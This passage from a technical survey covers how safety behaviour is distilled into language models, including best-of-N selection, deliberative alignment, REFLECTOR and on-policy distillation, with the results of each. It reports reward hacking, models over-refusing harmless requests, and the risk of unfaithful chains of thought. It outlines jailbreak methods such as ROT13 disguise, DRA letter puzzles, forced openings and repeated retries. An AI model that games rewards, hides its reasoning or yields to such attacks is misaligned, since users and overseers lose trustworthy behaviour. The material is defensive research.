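True quality peaks at about 82%, with nine or ten samples, and then falls while the reward model's score keeps rising steadily. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation or reward hacking. It can happen even with a good reward model, since this one puts only about 2% of pairs in the wrong order. Real reward models make more errors. Balashankar and colleagues used a large judge that agreed with human preferences on 76 to 78% of pairs, although people often agree with each other no more than that.

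Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in 2023, and Pukdee and colleagues cite their work as evidence that output quality can decline when N is too large. The results in *Faster WIND* may show a mild case. Two of the three methods scored lower with GPT-4 as the judge after longer training against a different preference model, although the drop of about 0.1 points could have other causes. The same kind of failure appeared in a safety setting in Anthropic's work on rewritten answers, where filtering with a preference model gave worse results than a simpler filter.

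At runtime, a developer who notices the problem can lower N or replace the reward model, and the next answer will be better. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) lists this as one of the main advantages of best-of-N, since a trained model must be retrained whenever preferences change. In the example, a student distilled from best-of-64 would give flawed answers 47% of the time in a single sample, with no reward model left to replace. Iterated distillation adds to the danger because each round of best-of-two doubles N, so four more rounds turn best-of-16 into best-of-256.

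The simplest remedy is to choose N carefully. Sriraman and Block prove that if the reward model orders most pairs of typical answers correctly, best-of-N with a well-chosen N achieves the best possible win rate. Choosing N well requires a measure of quality other than the reward model, such as human ratings of a sample of answers at each N.

Several other remedies change how the winner is selected:

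- Soft best-of-N picks among the samples at random, favouring those with higher rewards, so the top score doesn't always win.
- *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) adds a term to the reward that favours answers similar to the other samples.
- Sriraman and Block penalise selection for raising an answer's probability more than M-fold, and prove that performance then doesn't decay as N grows.

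If M were a strict limit of 10, the flawed answers in the example could never exceed 10%. But a rare good answer couldn't exceed ten times its original probability either, so protecting against the reward model's mistakes also makes it harder to learn anything new.

BOND and its relatives use only the ranking of answers, which gives them some protection against a reward model that scores one answer absurdly high. That answer influences the student no more than any other top-ranked answer would. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes BOND more resistant to reward hacking, but they didn't test it. Using only the ranking wouldn't help in the example above, because the ranking itself is wrong.

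### Training a model that will still run best-of-N

A developer with enough compute to run best-of-N at runtime might prefer to keep using it and train the model for it. InfAlign, a framework by Balashankar and colleagues, is designed for this. Ordinary training improves the typical answer. If the user will see only the best of four answers, the typical answer matters less, and it can be better to train the model to produce an occasional excellent answer, even at the risk of making others worse.

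They first sample 100 answers to each training prompt and replace the reward model's raw score with a percentile $u$ between 0 and 1, because raw scores are on different scales for different prompts. They then transform the percentile to suit the runtime method. For best-of-four they use $e^{10u}$, which rewards an answer at the 90th percentile about 55 times as much as a median one. Finally, they run standard reinforcement learning on the transformed reward.

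With best-of-four running, the trained model's win rate was up to 3% higher on helpfulness and up to 8% higher on summaries than that of the best competing method, in a comparison that included BOND and BoNBoN. BOND's reward, the logarithm of the percentile, is close to ideal for a model that answers once, but Balashankar and colleagues' calculations show that it isn't the best choice when best-of-four stays in place. It therefore helps to decide before training whether the runtime method will stay. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes a supervised version of the same idea, which maximises the probability that best-of-N, rather than a single sample, returns an expert's answer.

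InfAlign can also prepare a model for worst-of-N sampling, in which an attacker sends the same harmful request N times and keeps the worst result. A model that gives a harmful answer 1% of the time has a 47% chance of giving at least one in 64 attempts. To counter this, Balashankar and colleagues used the reward $-e^{-10u}$, which penalises the worst answers about 150 times as heavily as median ones and barely distinguishes good answers from excellent ones. On a harmlessness dataset, this raised the worst-of-N win rate by up to 5% over the best alternative.

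## Training on safety reasoning

Best-of-N chooses among finished answers, but a reasoning model can also work through a request in a chain of thought, which the user normally doesn't see, to improve its answer before giving it. If the prompt includes a safety policy, the model can use the chain of thought to work out which rules apply. A developer training a student model to do the same has to decide whether it should learn the reasoning as well as the answer.

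### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI kept the reasoning. In December 2024 Melody Guan and colleagues introduced deliberative alignment, which the company used to train its o-series reasoning models, including o1. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) sets out the procedure:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data.
2. Take prompts sorted by safety category, and put the policy text for the relevant category in the system prompt.
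3. Have the model reason about each prompt and answer it.
4. Score the results with a reward model that can also see the policy, and discard the poor ones.
5. Delete the policy text.
6. Fine-tune the model with SFT on the bare prompt, the reasoning and the answer.
7. Continue with reinforcement learning, using the same reward model.

The teacher and student start from the same model, and no human writes or labels the answers. Steps 2 to 6 are context distillation, which Meta used in a similar way for Llama 2. Meta trained its student only on answers, so the student had to infer the rules behind them. OpenAI also trains its student on reasoning that cites and applies the policy, so the student can learn what the rules are.

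The KL divergence makes the difference clearer. Let $C$ be the policy, $x$ the prompt, $r$ the reasoning and $y$ the answer, with $p$ the teacher and $q$ the student. The divergence splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(r \mid C,x)\,\big\|\,q(r \mid x)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{r}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid r,C,x)\,\big\|\,q(y \mid r,x)\big)\Big]$$

If the reasoning states the relevant rule and concludes that the model should refuse, the refusal follows whether or not the policy is in context, so the second part is small from the start. The student mainly has to learn to write that reasoning without the policy in context.

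In an example OpenAI gives from o1, a user sends a message in ROT13, a simple letter-substitution code, and tells the model to respond without printing the decoded text. In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the message, which asks how to pay for a porn site without the police tracing the payment. It recalls that the policy forbids helping people break the law, notes that the user is trying to trick it, and refuses.

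In step 7 the reward model scores the answers but not the reasoning. Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* points out that the training therefore selects for good reasoning only in the SFT stage. BlueDot Impact's *deliberative alignment* relates this to keeping the chain of thought faithful to how the model reached its answer. A model that loses reward for its written reasoning might learn to write something else.

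OpenAI reported that o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro both at resisting jailbreaks and at answering harmless questions that sound dangerous. These models differ in much more than their safety training, so the comparison doesn't show how much deliberative alignment contributed. OpenAI also reported strong generalization to situations outside the training distribution but gave no figures in its announcement.

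The baseline in Li and colleagues' experiments is a rough independent check. It reproduced only the supervised stage, and it helped one model much more than the other.

### The reasoning still costs compute

Deliberative alignment removes the policy text from each query, but the model still has to write its reasoning every time. In the earlier example of a 10,000-token system prompt, an ordinary answer cost one unit and the prompt added five. If the model also writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, that adds another 2.5 units:

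| | Policy at full price | Policy cached at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt, with reasoning | 8.5 | 4.0 |
| After deliberative alignment | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Ordinary answer | 1 | 1 |

Training removes two thirds of the extra cost if the policy isn't cached, but only a sixth if it is. With caching, the developer needs about 3.5 million queries to recover the cost of training on 50,000 examples. Saving money is therefore a weak reason to use deliberative alignment when the policy is easy to cache.

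A better reason is that the trained model may apply the policy more reliably. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) note that a policy prompt has to cover every kind of request, and that the model may miss the rule that applies. During training, the developer knows each prompt's category and can show the teacher only the relevant rules.

*Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) found that giving models safety codes at runtime made them less helpful in every case and less harmful only in some. Listing rules seemed to encourage models to match requests against the list, so they responded less well to harmless requests and still missed dangers the list didn't mention. Training models to reason about illustrative cases made them less harmful and reduced over-refusal. However, the comparison is between rules at runtime and cases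 in training, so it doesn't show that the same policy works better when trained into a model than when included in its prompt.

*Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) keeps the deliberation at runtime, for cases where the rules differ from one setting to the next.

### Deleting the reasoning as well

To give a deliberated answer with no more compute than an ordinary one, the student model must also skip the reasoning. Yu, Xu and colleagues at Meta tried this in *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (2024), on tasks unrelated to harmful requests. The title uses psychologists' terms for fast, automatic thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). The researchers had Llama-2-70B-chat write intermediate text before each answer, deleted that text, and fine-tuned the same model to give the final answer directly.

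They filtered the answers for consistency, without checking them against known correct answers. On most tasks they sampled several times and took the majority answer. When the task was to judge which of two responses was better, they swapped the order and discarded the example if the verdict changed.

| Task | Intermediate step | Direct answer | With the step | After distillation | Tokens, with the step and after |
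|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of words | Rephrase the question | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% | 42, 26 |
| Tracking coin flips | Rephrase the question | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% | 112, 50 |
| Trivia with a biased hint | Rewrite the question without the bias | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% | 147, 56 |
| Judging responses (agreement with people) | Score several criteria separately | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% | 2,118, 4 |
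| Grade-school maths | Work step by step | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% | 270, 18 |

Distillation worked on four of the five tasks, and on three of them the student beat its teacher. Some of the improvement comes from practice on a single kind of question. On the last-letters task, fine-tuning on the model's own direct answers, filtered the same way, raised accuracy from 30% to 69.5% without any rephrasing. The judging result is more impressive because it held on a different set of conversations, where agreement with people rose from 28% to 72%.

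The maths result was no better than the model's score when it answered directly, with eight worked questions and answers in its prompt. Yu and colleagues say that maths needs a very different kind of reasoning, and leave open when their method will work. Errors in the training data can't fully explain the result, because about 57% of the training answers were correct but the student got only 7% of the test questions right.

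A more likely explanation is that a model does a fixed amount of computation per token. Writing out the steps gives it more computation and lets it use the result of one step in the next. Without written steps, the student has to solve the whole problem before it writes the first digit of the answer.

Rephrasing a question or ignoring a hint is different, because the intermediate text mainly clarifies what the model should do. The model can learn that once in training and apply it to all questions of the same type. Coin-flip problems do require some tracking, but the student only has to work out whether the number of flips is odd or even. The student still wrote about 50 tokens per answer, so it may not have skipped the working entirely.

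Yu and colleagues also cite work that gradually removes the reasoning during training. The resulting model does much better than one trained with the reasoning removed all at once, but still not as well as one that writes its reasoning out.

If the same pattern holds for safety, a student could learn to refuse a plainly worded request for a weapon without reasoning, since it only has to recognize the request. The ROT13 message is harder because the model has to decode it before it can apply any rule. A student trained without reasoning would probably lose some protection against disguised requests but still do well on tests that use only plain ones.

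### Strong teachers and unsafe students

OpenAI's teacher and student were the same model, but other developers often take safety reasoning from a stronger model. Pathmanathan and Huang tested this with all 42 combinations of seven teachers and six students. The teachers were reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and the students were ordinary chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion.

The prompts came from *STAR-1* (2025), which provides about 41,000 prompts in eight safety categories, each paired with a policy based on the published rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Only the teachers saw the policy. The guard model Llama Guard 3 8B removed unsafe answers, and the students trained on the rest.

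Larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers to the training prompts, but Pathmanathan and Huang found no simple relation between a student's safety and its teacher's size or ability, even after reinforcement learning. Filtering out the harmful answers may partly explain this, because it could leave a weak teacher's examples about as safe as a strong teacher's. How easily the student can imitate the reasoning could then matter more. Methods such as ThinkSafe avoid a mismatch between teacher and student by having the student write its own safety reasoning.

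Learning from a weak 1.5-billion-parameter teacher lowered the 14-billion-parameter student's scores on general ability tests by 48 to 57%. A developer therefore can't choose a teacher on safety scores alone and has to test the resulting student.

A teacher can also reason well and still be unsafe. In *REFLECTOR* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one of these teachers, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, resisted only 10.4% of harmful requests from a set of real conversations. It was not given a policy in that test, which suggests that the teacher depends heavily on the policy and the filter.

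### Why the same student is safe on the next attempt

For each harmful request, Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers from their student models. In many cases where a single answer had been unsafe, more than half of the eight were safe. In these cases, the students had learned to respond safely but did so only some of the time.

Take 100 harmful requests, and suppose a student answers 10 of them unsafely 90% of the time, 40 of them unsafely 25% of the time, and the rest always safely. With one sample per request, the expected attack success rate is

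$$\frac{10 \times 0.9 + 40 \times 0.25}{100} = 19\%.$$

The failure rate falls to about 11% if a request counts as a failure only when most of its eight answers are unsafe, because nearly all of the 40 uncertain requests then pass. An attacker who can try each request eight times and needs only one harmful answer succeeds on about 46% of requests. Because answers to the same request vary, a better way of choosing among them could improve safety, but an attacker can also succeed by retrying.

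To find where the unsafe answers came from, Pathmanathan and Huang compared each student $q$ with its original model $p$, as it was before safety training. For an exchange of $L$ tokens, they averaged the KL divergence between the two models' predictions for each token:

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot \mid t_{<l})\,\big\|\,p(\cdot \mid t_{<l})\big)$$

The average difference between the student's predictions and the original model's tended to be lower for unsafe answers than for safe ones. Training may have changed how the student writes some answers while leaving others nearly unchanged. The averages for the two groups overlapped considerably, since most tokens in an answer have little to do with whether it is safe.

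The models' internal activations separated the groups better. The student's activations were more similar to the original model's at the last token of unsafe answers than at the last token of safe ones. This fits the idea that unsafe answers are left over from the original model, but it doesn't prove it. The original model would rarely write a refusal that reasons about policy, so the two models should differ more on safe answers whatever the cause of the unsafe ones.

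The comparison was still useful for choosing answers. Sampling eight answers and returning the one whose activations were least like the original model's cut the attack success rate by an average of 28 to 35% across three benchmarks, and by 22 to 48% after reinforcement learning. Choosing by KL divergence worked less well, and after reinforcement learning it made students less safe on two of the three benchmarks. Choosing the answer in which the student was most confident was worse still, and raised the attack success rate by 46 to 87% before reinforcement learning.

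Llama Guard filtered the training data, supplied the reward and judged the final answers, so these safety scores may be too favorable. The selection method also lowered scores by about 8% on maths and 11% on general knowledge. It is a form of best-of-N that requires eight answers per query and a second model in memory, so the protection that training was supposed to provide still requires extra computation at runtime.

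Even so, the training alone made the students harder to jailbreak. The success rate of PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps revising its jailbreak prompt, fell from 68% to 18% for a 7-billion-parameter student and from 88% to 68% for a 1-billion-parameter one.

### Checking in the middle of an answer

Reasoning before the answer helps most when the danger is visible at that point, but some jailbreaks hide it in a puzzle. One attack, DRA, puts certain letters of innocent phrases in brackets and asks the model to join them into a question and answer it. An ordinary chat model assembles the harmful question as it writes, and Ma and colleagues found that harmful content in such attacks appears only after about 20 tokens. By then, a model trained to refuse in its first sentence is past the point where it learned to refuse.

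REFLECTOR trains a model to stop partway through a harmful answer and correct it. For each of 1,500 DRA prompts, the model begins an answer and the researchers cut it off at a random point. GPT-5 then writes a short reflection, noting that the answer has become harmful and what the model should do instead, and the model continues from there to a safe ending. SFT on these examples, along with 500 ordinary instructions, teaches the model to write such reflections itself.

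Reinforcement learning then teaches the model when to use them. A harmless answer earns 1 point and a harmful one earns 0. Reflecting while answering adds 0.3 to the score for a harmless answer and subtracts 0.3 for a harmful one.

Ma and colleagues report how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct resisted four attacks of this kind:

| Attack | Original model | Told to critique itself | After SFT | After SFT and reinforcement learning |
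|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRA | 10.0% | 15.0% | 88.2% | 92.3% |
| PAP | 38.3% | 45.6% | 92.7% | 93.7% |
| ReNeLLM | 42.7% | 48.5% | 93.9% | 97.1% |
| DrAttack | 29.8% | 34.0% | 89.9% | 95.5% |

Training the model to check itself worked very well, while telling it to do so at runtime barely helped. The trained model learned from GPT-5's reflections, so this isn't a case of a student far outperforming its own teacher. Its resistance also extended beyond the attack used in training. With training data built from PAP, a persuasion-based attack, the model still resisted 90.6% of DRA attacks.

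Most of the gain came from SFT, but reinforcement learning made the model safer on plainly harmful requests and shortened its answers. On one set of harmful requests, the average answer grew from 296 tokens to 392 after SFT, then fell to 303 after reinforcement learning. On maths problems, the final model used 4% more tokens than the original, and its score rose from 84.5% to 90.2%. This adds much less computation at runtime than reasoning through a policy before every answer.

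Reinforcement learning without SFT, with an instruction describing the reflection format, gave 87.9% on DRA but lowered the score on a test of robustness to altered text from 58.3% to 54.2%. Removing the bonus for reflection also seemed to reduce safety, but three of the five scores reported for that version are identical to the SFT-only model's, so the comparison may contain an error.

The model introduces each reflection with a special token. When the researchers blocked this token, the model still resisted 90.8% of DRA attacks, so the correction doesn't depend on the token. An attack that put 16 examples of harmful compliance in the prompt was more effective, succeeding 28% of the time, compared with 100% against the original model.

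REFLECTOR's effect on harmless requests that sound dangerous is less clear. OpenAI used XSTest to measure over-refusal, but Ma and colleagues used it to check that the model refuses harmful requests. Their main tests of usefulness cover knowledge, maths and robustness, and a model could pass these while refusing too often elsewhere.

The reward could also encourage models to begin complying before they refuse. A model that refuses immediately earns 1 point, while one that reflects first and then refuses earns 1.3, even if it had begun to comply. In one training example, the assistant writes the first step of a cyberattack plan before it stops. A service that streams text to users would have to hold the answer back until the model had finished checking it.

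## Fixed examples compared with correction of the student's own answers

REFLECTOR's training examples start from harmful text that the model wrote itself. Most SFT data for safety lacks such text, because the teacher rarely writes it and a filter removes it when it does. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher corrects them.

### What stored answers leave out

Suppose a teacher's stored answers to harmful requests all open with a refusal. After SFT, the student opens with a refusal 95% of the time and with "Sure, here is" the other 5%. No training example continues from "Sure, here is", so SFT hasn't trained the student to recover from that opening, and it will probably continue as the original model would.

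SFT also gives every token equal weight. In a 200-token refusal, the first few words largely determine whether the model will help, but they make up only a few of the 200 terms in the loss. Most of the other terms train the student to copy the teacher's wording, which may disturb unrelated skills. Researchers call the loss of ability that comes with safety training the "safety tax".

In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues measured where in an answer a safety instruction changes a model's token probabilities. They took 500 answers that the small model Qwen3-0.6B had written to harmful requests and, at each token, compared the model's probabilities with and without an instruction to refuse. The probabilities differed most in the first ten tokens, and the gap shrank after about the thirtieth. The gap was also large at particular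 words, such as "Sure" and "Certainly", and at formatting that begins a structured answer, such as a title.

### The student writes and the teacher corrects

On-policy distillation handles each training prompt $x$ in three steps:

1. The student answers $x$ without the context $C$.
2. The teacher reads $C$, $x$ and the student's answer, and computes its own probabilities for the next token at every position.
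3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at each of those positions.

The teacher writes nothing. With $p$ for the teacher and $q$ for the student, as in ordinary context distillation, the loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim q(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\sum_t D\big(p(\cdot\mid C,x,y_{<t}),\;q(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

where $D$ is the KL divergence in either direction, or a mixture of the two. The answer $y$ now comes from the student. If it begins "Sure, here is", a teacher with an instruction to refuse may still give a high probability to "But" or "Wait", and the student learns to turn back at that point. Where the two models already agree, the loss is close to zero and training changes little.

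This loss treats the student's text as fixed and corrects one next-token distribution at a time. Minimising the divergence between whole answers instead can go badly wrong. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (Strauss, Fowl and Razin, 2026) shows that, with reverse KL, the whole-answer loss favours words after which the student and teacher agree, even if the teacher would rarely choose those words. At each step, it in effect multiplies the teacher's probability for a word by $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the divergence between the two models over the rest of the answer.

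Suppose the teacher would open its answer to a harmless request with "Sure" 80% of the time and "Sorry" 20%. A helpful answer is long and varied, so $d$ might be 4 nats after "Sure" but only 1 after "Sorry". The student then trains towards

$$\frac{0.2\,e^{-1}}{0.2\,e^{-1} + 0.8\,e^{-4}} \approx 83\%$$

for "Sorry". In an experiment by Strauss and colleagues, the teacher refused 17.5% of a set of harmless requests, and a student trained on whole answers refused nearly all of them. Students trained token by token didn't have this problem.

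### Which way round to put the KL

The two directions of KL rank imperfect students differently. Suppose the teacher nearly always refuses a harmful request, sometimes with an explanation:

| | Short refusal | Refusal with explanation | Harmful answer | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 60% | 39.9% | 0.1% | – | – |
| Student A | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.22 | 0.88 |
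| Student B | 98% | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.92 | 0.42 |

Forward KL is lower for student A, which gives both kinds of refusal but complies a fifth of the time, while reverse KL is lower for student B, which almost never complies but has nearly stopped explaining its refusals. *PolicyAlign* (2026) uses reverse KL, arguing that a safety method should above all keep the student from giving answers that break the policy.

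However, reverse KL is slow to teach a student something it almost never does. Suppose the teacher opens with "Sorry" 80% of the time and the student 0.1%. Under forward KL, the push on the score for "Sorry" is $0.8 - 0.001 \approx 0.8$. Under reverse KL, the push is only about 0.008, because it is multiplied by the student's probability. If the student already says "Sorry" 30% of the time, the two pushes are almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.47. Strauss and colleagues found the same pattern when they taught a model to use programming interfaces released after its training. Forward KL worked and reverse KL did poorly, though reverse KL did as well or better on tasks where the student was already fairly competent. A jailbreak that nearly always succeeds is therefore a hard case for reverse KL, because the student almost never refuses.

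The safety results don't clearly favor forward or reverse KL. Fu and colleagues tried both on Qwen3-0.6B. Forward KL gave fewer harmful answers than reverse KL (11.8% against 13.6%) but more refusals of harmless requests (10.3% against 8.5%), the opposite of what the table would suggest. An equal mixture gave 15.4% harmful answers and 6.4% refusals of harmless requests, and they chose it because users notice needless refusals most. They used one random seed, so differences this small may not be reliable.

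Reverse KL can also exaggerate a teacher's caution. In *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher a safety constitution and used reverse KL to train the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-4B. The trained model's answers beat the original model's in 64.5% of comparisons on safety but only 25% on helpfulness. When a user asked how circuses train elephants, the original model described the methods and called them abusive, while the trained model refused. The constitution had already made the teacher's answers short and guarded, and reverse KL narrowed the trained model's answers further. Adding some forward KL raised the helpfulness win rate to 45.9% but lowered the safety win rate to 50.8%, barely better than no training.

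### Distilling a safety prompt on-policy

In February 2026, Ye and colleagues compared on-policy context distillation with the ordinary kind, using reverse KL and a frozen teacher of the same size as the student. These are their results for a safety prompt about classifying harmful posts:

| Model | No prompt | With the prompt | Trained on stored answers | Trained on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
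| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7% | 75.3% | 77.2% | 79.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7% | 69.5% | 83.3% | 83.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.1% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 78.1% |

On-policy training helped two models slightly and made no real difference to the third. With only 500 test questions, gaps of one or two points could be due to chance. The task also doesn't test refusals.

The on-policy students forgot less. When Ye and colleagues distilled the safety prompt into a 3-billion-parameter model, the model's accuracy on medical questions ended up about 4 points higher with on-policy training than with stored answers. This makes sense because training on text the student already writes requires smaller changes to the student. Keeping the teacher frozen also helped. On a box-pushing puzzle, the student won 53.9% of games with a frozen teacher, but only 18.8% when the teacher's weights changed along with its own.

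### SafeChain, ThinkSafe and OPSA

Fu and colleagues ran the most direct test of on-policy training for refusals, published in May 2026. They compared three methods on five reasoning models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, taking the prompts from the same 40,000-prompt dataset:

- *SafeChain* (2025), the source of the dataset, supplies stored reasoning and answers from a larger external teacher, and the student trains on them with SFT.
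- ThinkSafe, a method introduced by Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, has the student write its own examples. For harmful prompts, it adds the instruction "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt." A guard model removes unsafe answers, and SFT trains the student on the rest.
- OPSA, Fu and colleagues' own method, trains on-policy. The teacher is a frozen copy of the student with an instruction to refuse harmful prompts and another to answer harmless ones helpfully.

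The safety score below is 100 minus the average of five failure rates, three for harmful answers and two for over-refusal. Reasoning is the average score on five tests of maths, science and coding. Both are averages over the five models:

| | Safety score | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 67.2 | 68.3 |
| SafeChain | 74.5 | 63.8 |
| ThinkSafe | 85.7 | 64.8 |
| OPSA | 89.7 | 67.9 |

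Most of the safety gain comes from replacing the external teacher with the student's own answers. OPSA adds another 4.0 points of safety and recovers 3.0 points of reasoning, so on average it lowers reasoning by less than half a point. Its safety gain over ThinkSafe was 8.9 points on the weakest model and 0.3 on the strongest, which had little room to improve. Fu and colleagues also varied the number of harmful prompts and the share of harmless ones on two small models, and OPSA beat ThinkSafe in 46 of 48 combinations.

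OPSA didn't win everywhere. On Qwen3-1.7B, it cut harmful answers from 13.8% to 3.9% compared with ThinkSafe, but over-refusal rose from 4.6% to 11.9%.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) later compared the two methods on three models in *EOPSA*, which also proposes their own method. OPSA again resisted more harmful requests than ThinkSafe, by 4 to 23 points. But it refused 6 to 13% of harmless requests, compared with 3 to 4% for ThinkSafe, and their reasoning scores differed by less than a point. OPSA's safety gain therefore looks solid, but its earlier advantages in reasoning and over-refusal may depend on the setup.

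OPSA and ThinkSafe also differ in more than whose text the student trains on. OPSA uses the teacher's full probabilities, while ThinkSafe uses single tokens, and only OPSA adds an instruction to be helpful on harmless prompts. Lee and colleagues tested part of this by training ThinkSafe on full probabilities for harmless prompts, still with stored text. On Qwen3-0.6B, this lowered the average of four failure rates from 29.7% to 26.4% and raised the reasoning score from 44.0% to 45.5%. Some of OPSA's advantage could therefore come from the full probabilities and be available without on-policy training.

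### Choosing the teacher's instruction

Fu and colleagues chose the teacher's instruction by its "teacher flip rate", the share of harmful requests for which it changes the model's most likely answer from unsafe to safe. The instruction they picked from GPT-5.5's 30 candidates forbids any partial help, including academic discussion.

To test whether the flip rate predicts results, they trained each of three models with three of the instructions. The weakest instruction, which told the model to "refuse silently", flipped 9 to 19% of requests, and the strongest flipped 54 to 78%. In all three models, a higher flip rate meant fewer harmful answers after training. The three instructions would fall in this order by chance one time in six for a single model, but much less often for all three models.

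Over-refusal rose with the flip rate in Fu and colleagues' figures, although they say it didn't. On one set of harmless requests, Qwen3-1.7B refused none after training with the weakest instruction, 9% with the middle one and 19% with the strongest. The flip rate measures only answers to harmful requests, so a developer who uses it alone to select an instruction won't detect whether that instruction makes the student too cautious.

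*SafeSteer* (2026) steers the teacher's internal activations towards refusal, which may make the teacher safer than an instruction would. With Qwen3-4B as the teacher, the average attack success rate was 0.07% with steering and 0.74% with a system prompt.

### Attacks that try more than once

Fu and colleagues also attacked the trained models in four ways, with 159 harmful requests. They used human-written jailbreak templates, forced the opening words of the model's answer, reworded requests persuasively, and had another model keep revising the prompt in response to feedback.

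OPSA's clearest gain was against forced openings. These attacks no longer worked at all on two of the Qwen3 models, and on the smaller DeepSeek-based model they succeeded 3.6% of the time, compared with 14.3% after ThinkSafe. This fits the finding that the safety signal is strongest in the first few tokens.

OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe on three of the five models against the attacker that kept revising its prompts. On Qwen3-0.6B, these attacks succeeded 33.8% of the time after OPSA and 25.8% after ThinkSafe. On-policy training may offer little extra protection here because only the answers come from the student. The developer chooses the training prompts in advance, and an attacker who repeatedly revises a prompt can end up with one very different from them.

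OPSA had a lower average attack success rate than ThinkSafe in 13 of the 20 combinations of model and attack, and a lower worst-case rate, which counts a request as broken if any attempt succeeds, in 14. The two measures can differ widely. Human-written templates succeeded against Qwen3-8B only 1.4% of the time after ThinkSafe and 0.7% after OPSA, but at least one template worked on 90.6% of requests after ThinkSafe and 61.6% after OPSA.

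An attacker who can make many attempts can be likely to succeed even when the average success rate is low. If an attacker has 150 templates and each independently has a 1.4% chance of working, the probability that at least one works is $1 - 0.986^{150} \approx 88\%$. Halving each template's success rate to 0.7% reduces this probability to 65%.

The measures can also move in opposite directions. On the smaller DeepSeek-based model, the templates' average success rate was higher after OPSA (31.5%) than after ThinkSafe (26.1%), but the share of requests that at least one template broke was lower (96.9% compared with 100%). A few requests were harder to break after OPSA than after ThinkSafe, while others were easier. The worst case is the relevant measure for an attacker with time to try every template, and both models remained easy to break by that measure.

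### When the teacher can't rescue the answer

A teacher that reads the student's text may also be misled by it. Liu and colleagues measured this by having an untrained student begin an answer to a harmful request and the instructed teacher finish it. The longer the student's opening was, the less often the teacher ended the answer safely. Late in a harmful answer, the teacher may predict more harmful text, which the student then trains on.

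The same thing happens outside safety. In *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026), students trained on problems they had failed matched the teacher's probabilities more closely but became less accurate on new problems. Once the text contains a wrong step, the teacher's probabilities are for continuing from that step, and may not favor returning to the correct solution.

A low loss can hide other failures. *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (2026) describes students that fall into endless repetition even though the teacher's predictions agree with theirs at nearly every token. These students were trained with a version of the loss that takes less compute and compares probabilities only for the token the student generated. This can train the student to avoid its usual token without training it to produce the teacher's most likely one, such as the marker that ends the answer. *Revisiting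 On-Policy Distillation* (2026) recommends comparing several likely tokens at each position instead.

Much of the signal also reflects style. Liu and colleagues found that about 8% of tokens accounted for 80% of the divergence, and 71% of those tokens reflected choices unrelated to safety, such as punctuation or wording. Their method, EOPSA, trains only on positions where the teacher's preferred word signals a refusal, a warning or a check for risk. It starts with the first 128 tokens of each answer and allows longer answers once the teacher can rescue at least 75% of them.

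On Qwen3-1.7B, EOPSA resisted 91.2% of harmful requests and refused 6.2% of harmless ones, compared with 88.7% and 10.6% for OPSA. EOPSA trained on about seven tokens per answer, while OPSA used about 800. On a DeepSeek-based model, EOPSA was also safer than OPSA but refused slightly more harmless requests.

### When the removed context comes back

In *When Context Returns* (June 2026), Wang and colleagues restored the context to students after training. All the students that got worse had trained on-policy. The drop could be large. Before training, a system prompt raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on medical questions from 60.0% to 73.2%. After training, the model scored 74.8% without the prompt and 65.3% with it. Of the questions it answered correctly without the prompt, it got 15.7% wrong with it.

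On the harmful-text task, restoring the prompt overturned 5 to 8% of correct answers, depending on the model. The highest rate was 41%, in a game of crossing a small grid without falling into a hole. This figure is harder to interpret because the researchers drew one random playthrough with the hints and one without, so luck alone could turn many wins into losses. The overall win rate is more informative, and it fell from 63.8% to 52.6% with the hints restored.

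The extra loss term that reduced this harm is

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,q(\cdot\mid C,x)\big)$$

Training treats the first distribution as fixed, so this term changes only how the student behaves with the context. The term adds one pass through the model to each training step. On the medical questions, the share of correct answers that the prompt overturned fell from 15.7% to 1.6%. Matching the student to the teacher separately with and without the context was less stable and gave lower accuracy.

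The extra term can lower performance when the student hasn't learned everything the context provides and still benefits from it. In one version of the grid game, a smaller student won 86.5% of games with the hints after ordinary on-policy training, but only 70.1% after training with the extra term.

A developer might want to train a safety prompt into a model and also keep using the prompt as a second layer of protection. These results suggest that the combination needs to be tested separately. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy and game wins, not refusals, and used a single training seed, so it is still an open question how restoring a safety prompt affects refusals.

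### The cost of live correction

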